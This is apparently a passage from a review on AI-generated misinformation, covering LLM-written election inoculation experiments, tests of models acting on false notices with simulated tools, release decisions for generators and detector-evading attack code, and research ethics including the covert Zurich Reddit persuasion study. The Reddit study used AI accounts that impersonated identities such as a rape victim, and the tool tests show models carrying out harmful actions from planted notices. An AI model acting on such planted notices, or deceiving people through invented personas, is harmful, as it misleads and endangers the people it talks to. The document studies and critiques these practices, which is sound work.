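In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters rated their belief in the rumours and their confidence in the election. Linegar and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one rumour, and to either the inoculation article or the control article. Everyone then read the Breitbart article promoting their rumour and answered the questions again. About a week later, 3,520 of them (82%) answered a third time. These are the averages from the first session, on scales from 0 to 10:

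| Measure | Control: before | Control: after | Inoculation: before | Inoculation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assigned rumour | 4.89 | 5.32 | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Belief in the voter-roll rumour, among those assigned to it | 4.78 | 5.79 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Belief in the assigned rumour, Democrats only | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.67 | 2.82 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | 6.62 | 6.25 | 6.69 | 6.52 |

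Belief rose by 0.43 points in the control group and fell by 0.07 in the inoculated group, a difference of half a point. Linegar and colleagues call this effect large, but its standardised size was 0.23, which researchers usually consider small. The inoculation mostly stopped the Breitbart articles from persuading people and did little to reduce their existing belief. It helped most with the voter-roll article, which was the most persuasive. It had no clear benefit for the article on the rumour about changing vote totals, but that article had not persuaded the control group either.

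The effect on belief was smaller after a week but still statistically significant. The inoculation also reduced the damage to people's confidence in the national count by 0.19 points, but that effect was no longer detectable a week later. Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the inoculation backfired among supporters of either party.

Like the inoculation article, the control article begins with exaggerated headlines, corrects them, and advises readers to be wary of sensational stories. Both groups therefore got some general advice about misinformation, and the half-point difference comes mainly from the material about elections. The inoculation might have looked more effective against a control article without this advice.

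### How much human work went into it

Linegar and colleagues refined the model's instructions instead of editing each article. Reviewers experienced in writing inoculation material read the model's drafts about voter fraud, and the researchers revised the instructions until a draft needed no more changes. They then used the same instructions for the other four rumours. The four fully automated articles seemed to work about as well as the one that received human feedback.

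This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the articles were about different rumours, so any effect of the human feedback is mixed up with differences between the rumours. With about 860 people per rumour, a moderate difference could also easily go unnoticed. Linegar and colleagues did not include the comparison in their preregistration, the public record of planned analyses filed before a study. They also acknowledge that their design can't compare a model's articles with ones written entirely by people.

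Four articles are also too few to show that automated refutations are reliable. If one generated article in five contained a serious mistake, a set of four would have none 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An election office that published hundreds of articles without checking them would probably publish some with mistakes.

The study appeared in Royal Society Open Science in 2026 with more cautious wording. The abstract, quoted in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*, says that once the instructions are finished, they can substantially reduce the human work needed for each rumour. It limits the conclusion to elections and leaves health and climate for future research. In another WashU article, Savat (2026), *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, the researchers add that human experts are still essential for developing and refining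 the material.

In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, published in August 2026, Linegar says the hardest part was making the false claim clear enough to understand but not persuasive enough to do harm. The model needed many revisions before it weakened claims instead of repeating them verbatim. The team has released a public demonstration that drafts articles from trusted facts, and is working with state officials on chatbots that explain each state's rules. Caltech's summary gives the impression that the effect on confidence in elections lasted a week, but only the effect on belief in the rumours did.

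### A second experiment with chatbots

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, repeated the test just before the election with 5,432 registered voters. This time GPT-4o delivered the inoculation through a conversation for about nine in ten participants and through an article for the rest. The chatbot followed a script based on the same generated articles and official facts, but could also answer questions. Control participants read or chatted about making a plan to vote and about voting rights for people with criminal convictions.

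Everyone then read two short articles alleging either voting by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls. The table shows how the inoculated group differed from the control group, in points on a 0-to-10 scale, with the two formats combined. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure | Straight after reading | About a week later, after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assigned rumours | −0.320 (0.054) | −0.200 (0.079) |
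| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.480 (0.088) | −0.436 (0.139) |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.163 (0.039) | +0.077 (0.070) |

The results were broadly similar to those of the first experiment, and the fall in belief lasted past the election. Conversations did not reduce belief noticeably more than articles, but only 624 people were assigned to articles, so a small difference could have gone undetected. Articles are also much cheaper to deliver. The effect was stronger among participants who spent more time on the material, though they may already have been more open to it.

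Surprisingly, the inoculation had a larger effect on rumours from the other topic than on the assigned ones. Linegar and colleagues interpret the effect on the other topic as broader resistance, much like umbrella protection. However, participants had just read two articles supporting the assigned rumours and none supporting the others, so the inoculation had less persuasion to counteract on the other topic. Participants may also have become less willing to believe any allegation of election problems, including true ones.

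Confidence in the count is harder to interpret after the election because supporters of the winning side usually become more confident. Republicans' confidence shifted by about one point relative to other voters, several times the effect of the inoculation. That shift could have hidden a small lasting effect.

### Practising on generated news

People could practise judging generated news instead of reading a lesson. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Eroding the Truth-Default*, 154 people made 918 judgements on JudgeGPT, a website that shows news items written by people and by several language models. For each item, they moved one slider between "real" and "fake" and another between "human" and "machine". The researchers propose that such practice could work as a "digital vaccine".

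Loth and colleagues' evidence for learning is that the human-or-machine score fell early in a session. But a lower score only means participants thought the items were more likely to be human-written. The items came in random order, so an accurate judge's average should have stayed about the same. Participants also rated items as more legitimate later in a session, although the researchers mention growing scepticism as a possible explanation. Overall, participants gave human and machine writing similar scores on both sliders.

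People who said they were more familiar with fake news judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 for authorship and 0.29 for legitimacy. This does not show that practice helps, because these people may differ in other ways, such as education. The average participant made only about six judgements, and the study had no control group and no later test.

Practice with generated news could plausibly help people resist misinformation, since Loth and colleagues cite earlier research in which inoculation games improved resistance. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people either to practise on generated news with feedback or to do something else, then test both groups later on new, human-written misinformation. The main score should measure how well people judge truth, because people who only learned to spot machine writing would make the same mistake as the detectors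 that treated every machine-written article as false.

### Discernment and general distrust

A lesson can lower belief in false claims by making people suspicious of everything. Researchers therefore measure *discernment*:

discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Suppose people rate their belief in true and false news stories from 0 to 10, before and after one of two lessons:

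| | True stories | False stories | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| After a lesson that says "trust nothing" | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| After a lesson that explains a trick | 6.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Both lessons lower belief in false stories by 1.5 points, so they would look equally effective in a study that used only false stories. But the first lesson doesn't make people any better at telling true stories from false ones. It would mostly make someone who sees 19 true stories for every false one doubt true stories.

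General distrust does not seem to explain the results of the election experiments. Linegar and colleagues report that inoculated people in the first experiment also became more confident in true facts about elections, and that inoculated people in both experiments had more confidence in the national count than the control group. The second paper also cites a 2026 meta-analysis finding that inoculation helps people distinguish reliable from unreliable information, though its evidence is not specific to generated material. A more demanding test would include accurate reports of real election errors, such as a county that miscounted some ballots. If inoculated people rejected these too, they would have learned to trust elections without learning to judge claims about them.

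Some inoculation deliberately lowers trust in a whole type of source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a warning designed to reduce trust in AI-generated information and compared it with correcting the misinformation afterwards. Such a warning needs especially careful testing of whether people can still tell true information from false, because honest journalists and election offices use the same models. Readers who took the warning literally would also distrust an inoculation article written by a model.

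### Decay and the risk from the dose

In the second election experiment, the effect on the assigned rumours after a week was about 63% of its original size. That figure is rough, because the later effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35 points. If protection fades after about two weeks, as in the evidence that Bruns and colleagues cite, voters inoculated in August might have little protection left by November. Language models make reminders easy to produce, but each reminder that includes a weakened dose also repeats the falsehood.

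When people are scrolling and nobody has asked them to look for manipulation, they may also fail to use what they have learned. Participants in the election experiments had an unusually good chance to apply the lesson because they read the rumour straight after the inoculation and then answered questions about it.

The election experiments provide some evidence that showing people a weakened rumour does not make them believe it more. Inoculated participants read the rumour twice, once in weakened form and once at full strength, and on average believed it slightly less than before. However, all participants read the full-strength article before answering again, so the effect of the inoculation article alone is unknown.

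Most people who receive a warning might never have heard the rumour otherwise. If only one person in 20 would have heard it, a half-point benefit for that person averages 0.025 points across everyone. The warning would cancel that benefit if it raised belief in the rumour by 0.03 points among the other 19. So it makes sense to wait until a rumour is spreading and to start with the people most likely to see it. But many of them will have heard it already, and for them the warning works partly as a correction. Linegar and colleagues cite evidence that inoculation can still help after exposure.

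A lesson about a manipulation technique avoids some of this risk because its example can be about something trivial, such as a museum's opening date. A forewarning with a refutation but no example would avoid more of it, and researchers could test whether leaving out the example makes the message less effective.

### Inoculating language models

Some researchers have tried similar messages on language models, though models are only loosely comparable to people. A warning in a model's instructions does not carry over to the next conversation unless the developer includes it again.

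Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, assembled MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles. Trained annotators working with fact-checkers labelled 584 of them as disinformation and recorded which of five aims each seemed to have:

- undermining public institutions
- changing political views
- undermining international alliances
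- promoting hostility between social groups
- promoting anti-scientific views.

The researchers' method has a model look for each aim in a text and explain its answers. The model then receives this analysis and a warning that the text may hide a malicious purpose, and decides whether the text is disinformation. The method resembles the group's earlier method, which analysed persuasion techniques.

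Modzelewski and colleagues tested these instructions with five models on five English collections and compared them with three other sets, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778. The gain was larger for articles (0.731 to 0.805) than for social media posts (0.686 to 0.720), which offer less text to analyse. On texts published after the models' training data ended, F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.849. The gains were larger in six other languages, where F1 rose by about 20% on average, from roughly 0.69 to 0.83.

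These gains are useful, but the method leaves out the central idea of inoculation, which is to show a weakened example beforehand. The model analyses only the text it must judge, so the method is closer to careful reading. The labels also assume that credible articles have no malicious aim. A model using this method could label an article as disinformation when it accurately criticises a government or an alliance.

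Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, did test weakened examples, and measured whether they changed what models do. The researchers wrote 196 false notices with the help of language models and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. The notices asked for passwords or payments, or announced changes to schedules and locations. Five models first rated each notice's credibility, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for doing so. The table shows how often they carried out the harmful or legitimate action:

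| Model | Harmful, no warning | Harmful, plain warning | Harmful, warning with generated example and refutation | Legitimate, no warning | Legitimate, plain warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

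Adding a generated example and refutation never worked better than the plain warning, and for Llama it was clearly worse. The warning also made some models less useful. With it, Gemini carried out far fewer harmful actions but also only about half as many legitimate ones. Some of the false notices were impossible to detect, since the models had no way to check whether a meeting had really moved.

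With no warning, the models still acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. When Kanaan and colleagues did not ask for ratings, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, so asking about credibility was itself a partial defence. A test that draws attention to credibility can therefore make models look more resistant than they are, as it can with people scrolling through social media.

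A related experiment shows how general distrust can reduce discernment. Gemma 2 27B rated genuine information 0.61 points more credible than generated news stories on a seven-point scale. An unrelated message lowered the model's ratings of the generated stories by 0.19 points and of the genuine information by 0.30, so the gap shrank to 0.50. Kanaan and colleagues had selected the generated stories for seeming credible and worth sharing, and an audit of 150 generated stories found 114 true and none verifiably false, so the experiment did not strictly compare true information with false.

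Generated falsehoods were more useful as training data than as examples in a warning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 generated false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scam messages and false claims. When the models rated a message's credibility before acting, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma. Legitimate actions hardly changed for Llama but fell from 98% to 84% for Gemma. Without the rating step, Gemma still acted on 44% of the attacks and Llama on 71%. Llama's results without that step also varied so much between training runs that its improvement could have been due to chance.

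## Does this research help defenders more than attackers?

Nobody has measured whether this research helps defenders more than attackers. Other researchers have gained detectors and test material from it, but there is little evidence that platforms or fact-checkers use them. Published accounts of real campaigns describe operators using general-purpose language models, not generators or attack code from research papers. The balance probably depends on what researchers release. A finding or a fixed set of examples adds little to what propagandists can already do, but a tool built to evade a system in daily use could add a lot.

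### Counting only what a release adds

Publishing a propaganda generator does little extra harm if better ones are already free. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the extra part *marginal risk*, meaning the increase in deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow. They were writing about open-weight models, but the idea also applies to a paper, a dataset or a detector. Their framework covers only risks, so a decision about publication also needs an estimate of the marginal benefit:

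net benefit = harm prevented − harm enabled

Both terms are measured against what would have happened without the release. If each side's gain is steady once it adopts the result, this becomes:

net benefit = b × (T − t_d) − h × (T − t_a)

Here b is the harm defenders prevent each month, and h is the extra harm attackers cause each month. T is the number of months considered, and t_d and t_a are how many months defenders and attackers, respectively, take to adopt the result.

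Suppose false claims mislead 1,000 people a month, and a researcher publishes code that gets more such claims past automated fact-checking. Propagandists who adopt the code mislead another 100 people a month. Platforms that use it to improve their systems protect 30% of their readers who would otherwise have been misled. If those platforms have half of all readers, they protect 150 people a month. These are the totals after a year:

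| Who adopts the code, and when | People protected | Extra people misled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms with half of all readers after 2 months, propagandists after 4 | 1,500 | 800 | +700 |
| Platforms with half of all readers after 9 months, propagandists after 1 | 450 | 1,100 | −650 |
| Platforms with a tenth of all readers after 2 months, propagandists after 4 | 300 | 800 | −500 |
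| Platforms with half of all readers after 9 months, propagandists already had an equivalent tool | 450 | 0 | +450 |

The code is the same in every row. In the second row, the platforms would have to adopt it within about four and a half months to break even over the year. A longer period favours slow defenders, and after two years that case would be almost even. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any of the research discussed here.

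The cost of writing propaganda is easier to estimate. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported pay and workloads at Russian operations to estimate that a human-written social media post costs about 44 cents. Musser's average assumptions imply that a model whose drafts are usable 70% of the time cuts this to about 14 cents, including the time a person spends reviewing drafts. A model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time saves only about one cent more. A new generator built for research is usually like the second model, a small improvement on what propagandists can already use. Writing is also only part of a campaign's budget, and Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts may cost more.

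However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that successive releases can add up to a substantial risk even if each one looks acceptable. For example, ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) goes further and says researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what they would want everyone in their field to do. This rule is sensible for a field whose members can coordinate, but it is less useful once a capable tool is public, because withholding further work won't make that tool unavailable.

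Few studies measure marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, including Musser's, and judged six incomplete. Musser's study did not cover existing defences or supply evidence of marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk these models add over closed ones.

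### The case for publishing

Defenders need strong examples to train and test against. Zellers and colleagues found that a detector trained on at most 256 articles by the largest version of Grover did no better than chance. Adding articles by a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. A detector trained on thousands of articles by the largest version reached about 92%. This supports releasing generators, but it also shows that releasing a weaker one can provide much of the benefit.

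A second argument is that secrecy protects little when capable open-weight models already exist. A company can monitor a closed model and ban propagandists, who then have to open new accounts or go back to human writers. Musser estimated that this could cost a campaign of ten million posts up to about $3.5 million. If an open-weight model were 90% as good, that maximum would fall below $250,000, because the operator would switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models has since narrowed considerably, which strengthens the argument.

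Secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who could fix them. An operator who does not know that vague wording misleads their fact-checking system has no reason to test for it. Publication helps most when defenders would not have found the weakness themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large platforms employ many AI researchers, who may well discover such weaknesses independently. A small fact-checking organisation would probably learn more from a published attack, though it may have nobody who can use the paper to improve its system.

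### The case for holding back

Much of the case for openness comes from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. A fix may take only weeks to write and can reach every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Similarly, warning readers that any article might be machine-written burdens them and may make them distrust true articles.

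This objection is stronger for propaganda aimed at readers than for attacks on fact-checking systems, because an operator can update a fact-checking system centrally. But someone must first find a defence that works, and Leite and colleagues tested none against their attack.

A defender also has to stop every version of a message, because an attacker needs only one to get through. Attack code can make many versions and pick the best, so an optimised attack gives attackers more than a demonstration that attacks are possible. In the tests by Leite and colleagues, choosing the most effective rewording for each claim did far more damage than choosing a persuasion technique at random. The attacker's advantage is smaller in practice than this result suggests, because a message that gets past a fact-checking system still needs an audience.

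A detector can also help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a test in which researchers used Grover's detector to discard the articles it could detect. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on them. A propagandist with a copy of a platform's detector could likewise discard the articles it detects and publish the rest.

### Four release decisions

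OpenAI announced GPT-2, a general-purpose text generator, in February 2019 but released only a small version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned about misuse, including misleading news articles. It acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who complained that the model was nothing special. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

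Zellers explained the different choice made for Grover in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. The danger was limited because Grover's articles were imperfect and people still had to direct it, other groups could easily build something similar, and research on defences required access to the model itself. More recent researchers have also made different choices:

| Work | What the public could get | What the researchers held back | Main reasons they gave |
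|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Four versions between February and November 2019, smallest first, and a detector | The larger versions, which selected partners could study earlier | Time to assess misuse and prepare for it |
| Grover (Zellers and colleagues) | Code and smaller versions | The largest version, which went to more than 30 research teams and, several months later, to everyone | Limited danger, easy copying, and use as a detector |
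| Attacks on fact-checking (Leite and colleagues) | Attack code that anyone may reuse and modify | No access restrictions on the code | The persuasion techniques were already well documented, and exposing weaknesses helps others fix them |
| Propaganda written to order (Jose and colleagues) | The paper, including the instructions given to the models | The fine-tuning dataset, available on request | The study was only marginally helpful to malicious actors, and the data were for research |

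The claim that others could build the same generators was correct for both GPT-2 and Grover. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version. Grover's largest version cost only about $35,000 to train. Later campaigns had little need for research generators because they could use general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude.

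However, attackers who could build a tool may not bother to. Musser observes that faked images and videos remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, and became more common in disinformation generally once easy-to-use image generators appeared. A ready-made tool could therefore make misuse more widespread even if skilled attackers could have built it themselves. Easy replication is a better reason to publish the idea than to publish a polished program.

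The claim that defenders need the material has more support in research than in practice. For example, Huang and McKeown trained the released Grover to detect human-written disinformation, though an ordinary RoBERTa detector did better on the PolitiFact articles. Zellers and colleagues recommended that platforms scan news articles automatically, as video sites scan uploads. But neither they nor the researchers behind the other three releases report that a platform or fact-checking organisation adopted their work. Accuracy is one obstacle, since OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own detected about 95% of GPT-2's text. In 2026, Wei and colleagues still listed deploying trustworthy verification systems among the field's main open problems.

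It is harder to check whether attackers gained little. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But the public had not yet had access to that version, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also pointed out that readers rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. The medium version had scored 6.07, so the last two releases together raised the score by more than the last one alone. OpenAI's partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

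Leite and colleagues are right that the persuasion techniques were already public. Their contribution was to show which techniques work best against a fact-checking system and to supply code that tries them automatically. Restricting the code would have made misuse less convenient, but readers of the paper would still have learned that vague wording worked best.

Jose and colleagues make a good case that their paper adds little to what propagandists can already do, since several popular models wrote propaganda when simply asked. But this also weakens the case for restricting the dataset, because readers can generate similar articles with the published instructions. The dataset's pairs of propaganda and neutral articles on the same subjects are harder to replace, and the researchers used them to train Llama to write far less propaganda. A developer trying to make a model safer therefore seems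 to lose more from the restriction than a propagandist does. Somebody could use the pairs to train a model to write more propaganda, but most models that already comply would not need that training.

### Which outputs carry the most risk?

Researchers can publish one output of a project and withhold another. The table ranks outputs from lowest to highest typical risk, assuming that each is better than what is already available:

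| Output | Main use for defenders | Main use for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| General findings | Show which weaknesses to test for | Show which methods are worth trying |
| Static datasets | Train detectors and compare them on the same examples | Supply a limited number of texts, which go out of date |
| Detectors | Screen articles or accounts | Show which texts would escape detection |
| Generators | Produce new training and test material | Produce new propaganda on any subject |
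| Optimised evaders | Test a system against a determined opponent | Turn messages that a system would catch into ones it misses |

Shevlane and Dafoe expect a publication to matter most to people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it. A new scientific idea helps experts, code helps people who could not write it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train one. A small company selling disinformation might gain much more from a released evader than a state agency with its own AI researchers would.

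Static datasets pose relatively little risk because they don't cover new events and can't produce text at an attacker's request. They can still be valuable to defenders. Instead of building their own test set, for example, RADAR's developers tested their detector on the altered news stories that Chen, Huang and Dhingra had generated.

The order can change in particular cases. Publishing a copy of the detector that protects a large platform could be riskier than publishing another ordinary generator, though a detector that nobody uses is of little value to an attacker. A generator that writes no better than free models gives an attacker almost nothing new. A finding that reveals a simple, previously unknown weakness might be dangerous even without code.

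Evaders rank highest because they are built to defeat a defence, which a general-purpose model does less reliably without feedback. It is uncertain whether an evader built in a laboratory would work against a real platform. The altered news stories misled five detectors that were not used to create them, which suggests that evasion can carry over to other detectors. If rewordings that mislead one fact-checking system usually mislead others, an attacker could practise on a free model without access to the platform's own system.

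## What safeguards does such research need?

Researchers can prevent much of the harm from generated falsehoods before they decide what to publish. They can choose claims that would do little damage if they spread, limit who handles the text, get participants' consent, and correct any false beliefs afterwards. Several studies have measured how well corrections work, but the case for most of the other safeguards rests on reasoning and a few projects that went wrong.

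### Before generating anything

The simplest safeguard is to use propaganda that already exists. Goldstein and colleagues took their human-written articles from campaigns that others had exposed, so the human-written half of their comparison required no new propaganda. Researchers can also use archived text to train a classifier of persuasion techniques. But archived text can't show what a new model can write, and people who read it in an experiment still need a correction.

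If a study needs new text, invented claims are usually safer than real ones. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants read made-up evidence that people who take risks become better firefighters. Few participants would come to harm if they went on believing this. But people have no firm views on such a subject, so their minds may be easier to change than they would be about politics.

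Claims that fact-checkers have already refuted are more realistic, and they come with a correction. But participants may have seen the refutation, and a language model may have been trained on it.

Researchers can also avoid real publication. Jose and colleagues had models write propaganda but, for ethical reasons, did not build agents that would plan and publish it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts because they did not want to cause anyone to post conspiracy theories. Both choices leave some uncertainty about what would happen outside the laboratory.

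### While the text is in use

A closed system keeps false text away from people who have not agreed to see it. Velez and colleagues ran their chatbot on their own platform and stored its conversations in a university account. Software alerted the team immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that someone could respond. Running such a platform is expensive, because theirs needed web search, voice and other features to compete with the chatbots people already used.

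The team should also record which model wrote each text, what instructions the model received, and whether the text is meant to be true. Without these records, someone can later mistake a false text for a true one, and other researchers can learn less from the data. The records will contain the most effective instructions and texts in one place, so the team should restrict access to them more tightly than to the finished dataset.

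Annotators may read hundreds of manipulative texts, far more than any participant. Jose and colleagues recruited volunteers from their own research group, trained them, and held regular discussions where the volunteers could raise ethical concerns. Colleagues are easy to support, but they may find it hard to say no and may share the researchers' expectations. Researchers could easily let annotators skip texts and give them the correct facts alongside each claim.

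### Ethics review and consent

An ethics committee can spot risks a team has overlooked, but its approval is weak evidence that a study is safe. American universities classed the experiments by Velez and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues as exempt, a category for research they consider low-risk. Both teams did more than that status requires. The experiments with debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues went through reviews at both the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

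Consent means that people know they are in a study and have agreed to its risks, but researchers don't have to reveal everything. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might see persuasive information, but not that the chatbot would argue about universal basic income. Costello and colleagues warned that some information might be inaccurate. In the experiments with debaters, participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

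Consent can make a study less realistic, since people who expect persuasion may resist it. It also limits who takes part. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. The people they went on to study were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people without their consent. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

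*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes how language models drafted 16 replies to a post, another model selected the best, and a semi-automated account published it. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a model first inferred the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

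Profiled replies earned deltas 18% of the time, unprofiled ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The comparison favours the models because each of their replies was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure included every direct reply, however casual. The team also dropped more than half of its 1,061 posts because somebody had deleted them. Profiling was the most intrusive part of the experiment, yet it added only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

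The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed some social, professional or personal identity in the first person. They could not compare the models because the release does not show which one wrote each comment.

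The researchers argued that members of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently did not consider invented accounts of trauma harmful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that they falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had consented.

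The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. Velez and colleagues later tested hidden persuasion over eight weeks with people who had consented. People may behave differently when they know they are in a study, and none of these alternatives would have answered exactly the same question, but they could have answered much of it.

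Accounts of the ethics review conflict. The team said in its summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and nobody made sure that the study followed it. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The moderators, however, reported that a university commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

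Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The team had noted that no forum member suspected the comments came from AI. But Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

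The harm went beyond the people who received the replies. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the experiment had also wronged the groups whose members the accounts impersonated, and warned that companies use ethical failures as an excuse to restrict legitimate research (*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, 2025, reproduced in the AI Incident Database).

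### Does debriefing work?

*Debriefing* means telling participants after a study what was false and why the researchers showed it to them. In misinformation research, its main purpose is to keep people from leaving with a false belief. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* notes that American review boards require debriefing statements, although there is little evidence that these statements work.

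The available results on debriefing are fairly encouraging. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs, false memories and the stories' small effects on what people planned to do about their health had all declined, though some of the decline in false memories could have been ordinary forgetting. The debriefing also made people less likely to believe fake stories they had not seen before.

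Debriefing does not correct everyone's false beliefs. *Unringing the bell* describes a study that led people to believe in events that had never happened. Before the debriefing, 52% believed in the false event. Immediately afterwards 7% did, and three days later 8% did (eight of the 101 people who answered again). In a study with thousands of participants, a similar failure rate would leave hundreds of people misinformed.

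Costello and colleagues used a more thorough method. After a model had argued participants into a conspiracy theory, they read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A second model then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. Average belief in the theory fell below its level before the first conversation, whether the first model had no safeguards or was the standard GPT-4o. But the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so they can't show that the drop lasted. The original conversations had also made people more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, but the final rating covered only the one they had discussed.

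Researchers cannot correct some false claims during the debriefing because the outcome is not yet known. In the quiz experiment described in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the debriefing gave the right answers to every question except those about future events. The researchers learned those answers two weeks later. Researchers who mislead participants about a forecast should contact them again once the outcome is known.

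Beliefs can also outlast a retraction when people have come up with their own reasons for them. Someone who has worked out why bold firefighters would do well may still find the idea plausible after learning that the evidence was invented. The firefighter study found that awareness training and counter-speech both reduced this effect. A good debriefing therefore needs to explain what is true as well as reveal that the earlier material was false. Researchers should check whether it worked a week or more later, although follow-up costs money and some participants will not return.

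### After the study

Researchers have to decide how much material others need to check their results. Velez and colleagues printed the full instructions for their persuasive chatbot, which let readers judge how restrained it was and give a propagandist little that is new. Costello and colleagues put the conversations from their study online, so anyone can see exactly how the models argued, but can also read a model's best case for a conspiracy theory.

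Researchers have more reason to withhold texts selected for misleading people or evading a system, and the instructions that produced them, than to withhold a random sample. They can publish their method, numerical results and the random sample, and share the rest with researchers who identify themselves and explain why they need it. Vetting takes time, may exclude people without a university post, and can't stop a recipient from passing on a copy.

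Marking generated text as machine-written helps prevent it from reappearing as real news. But if only the false articles in a training set carry a mark in their text, a detector can learn to rely on that mark, which is another clue to authorship, instead of learning to recognise falsehoods. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the labels in a separate file or by marking true and false texts alike.

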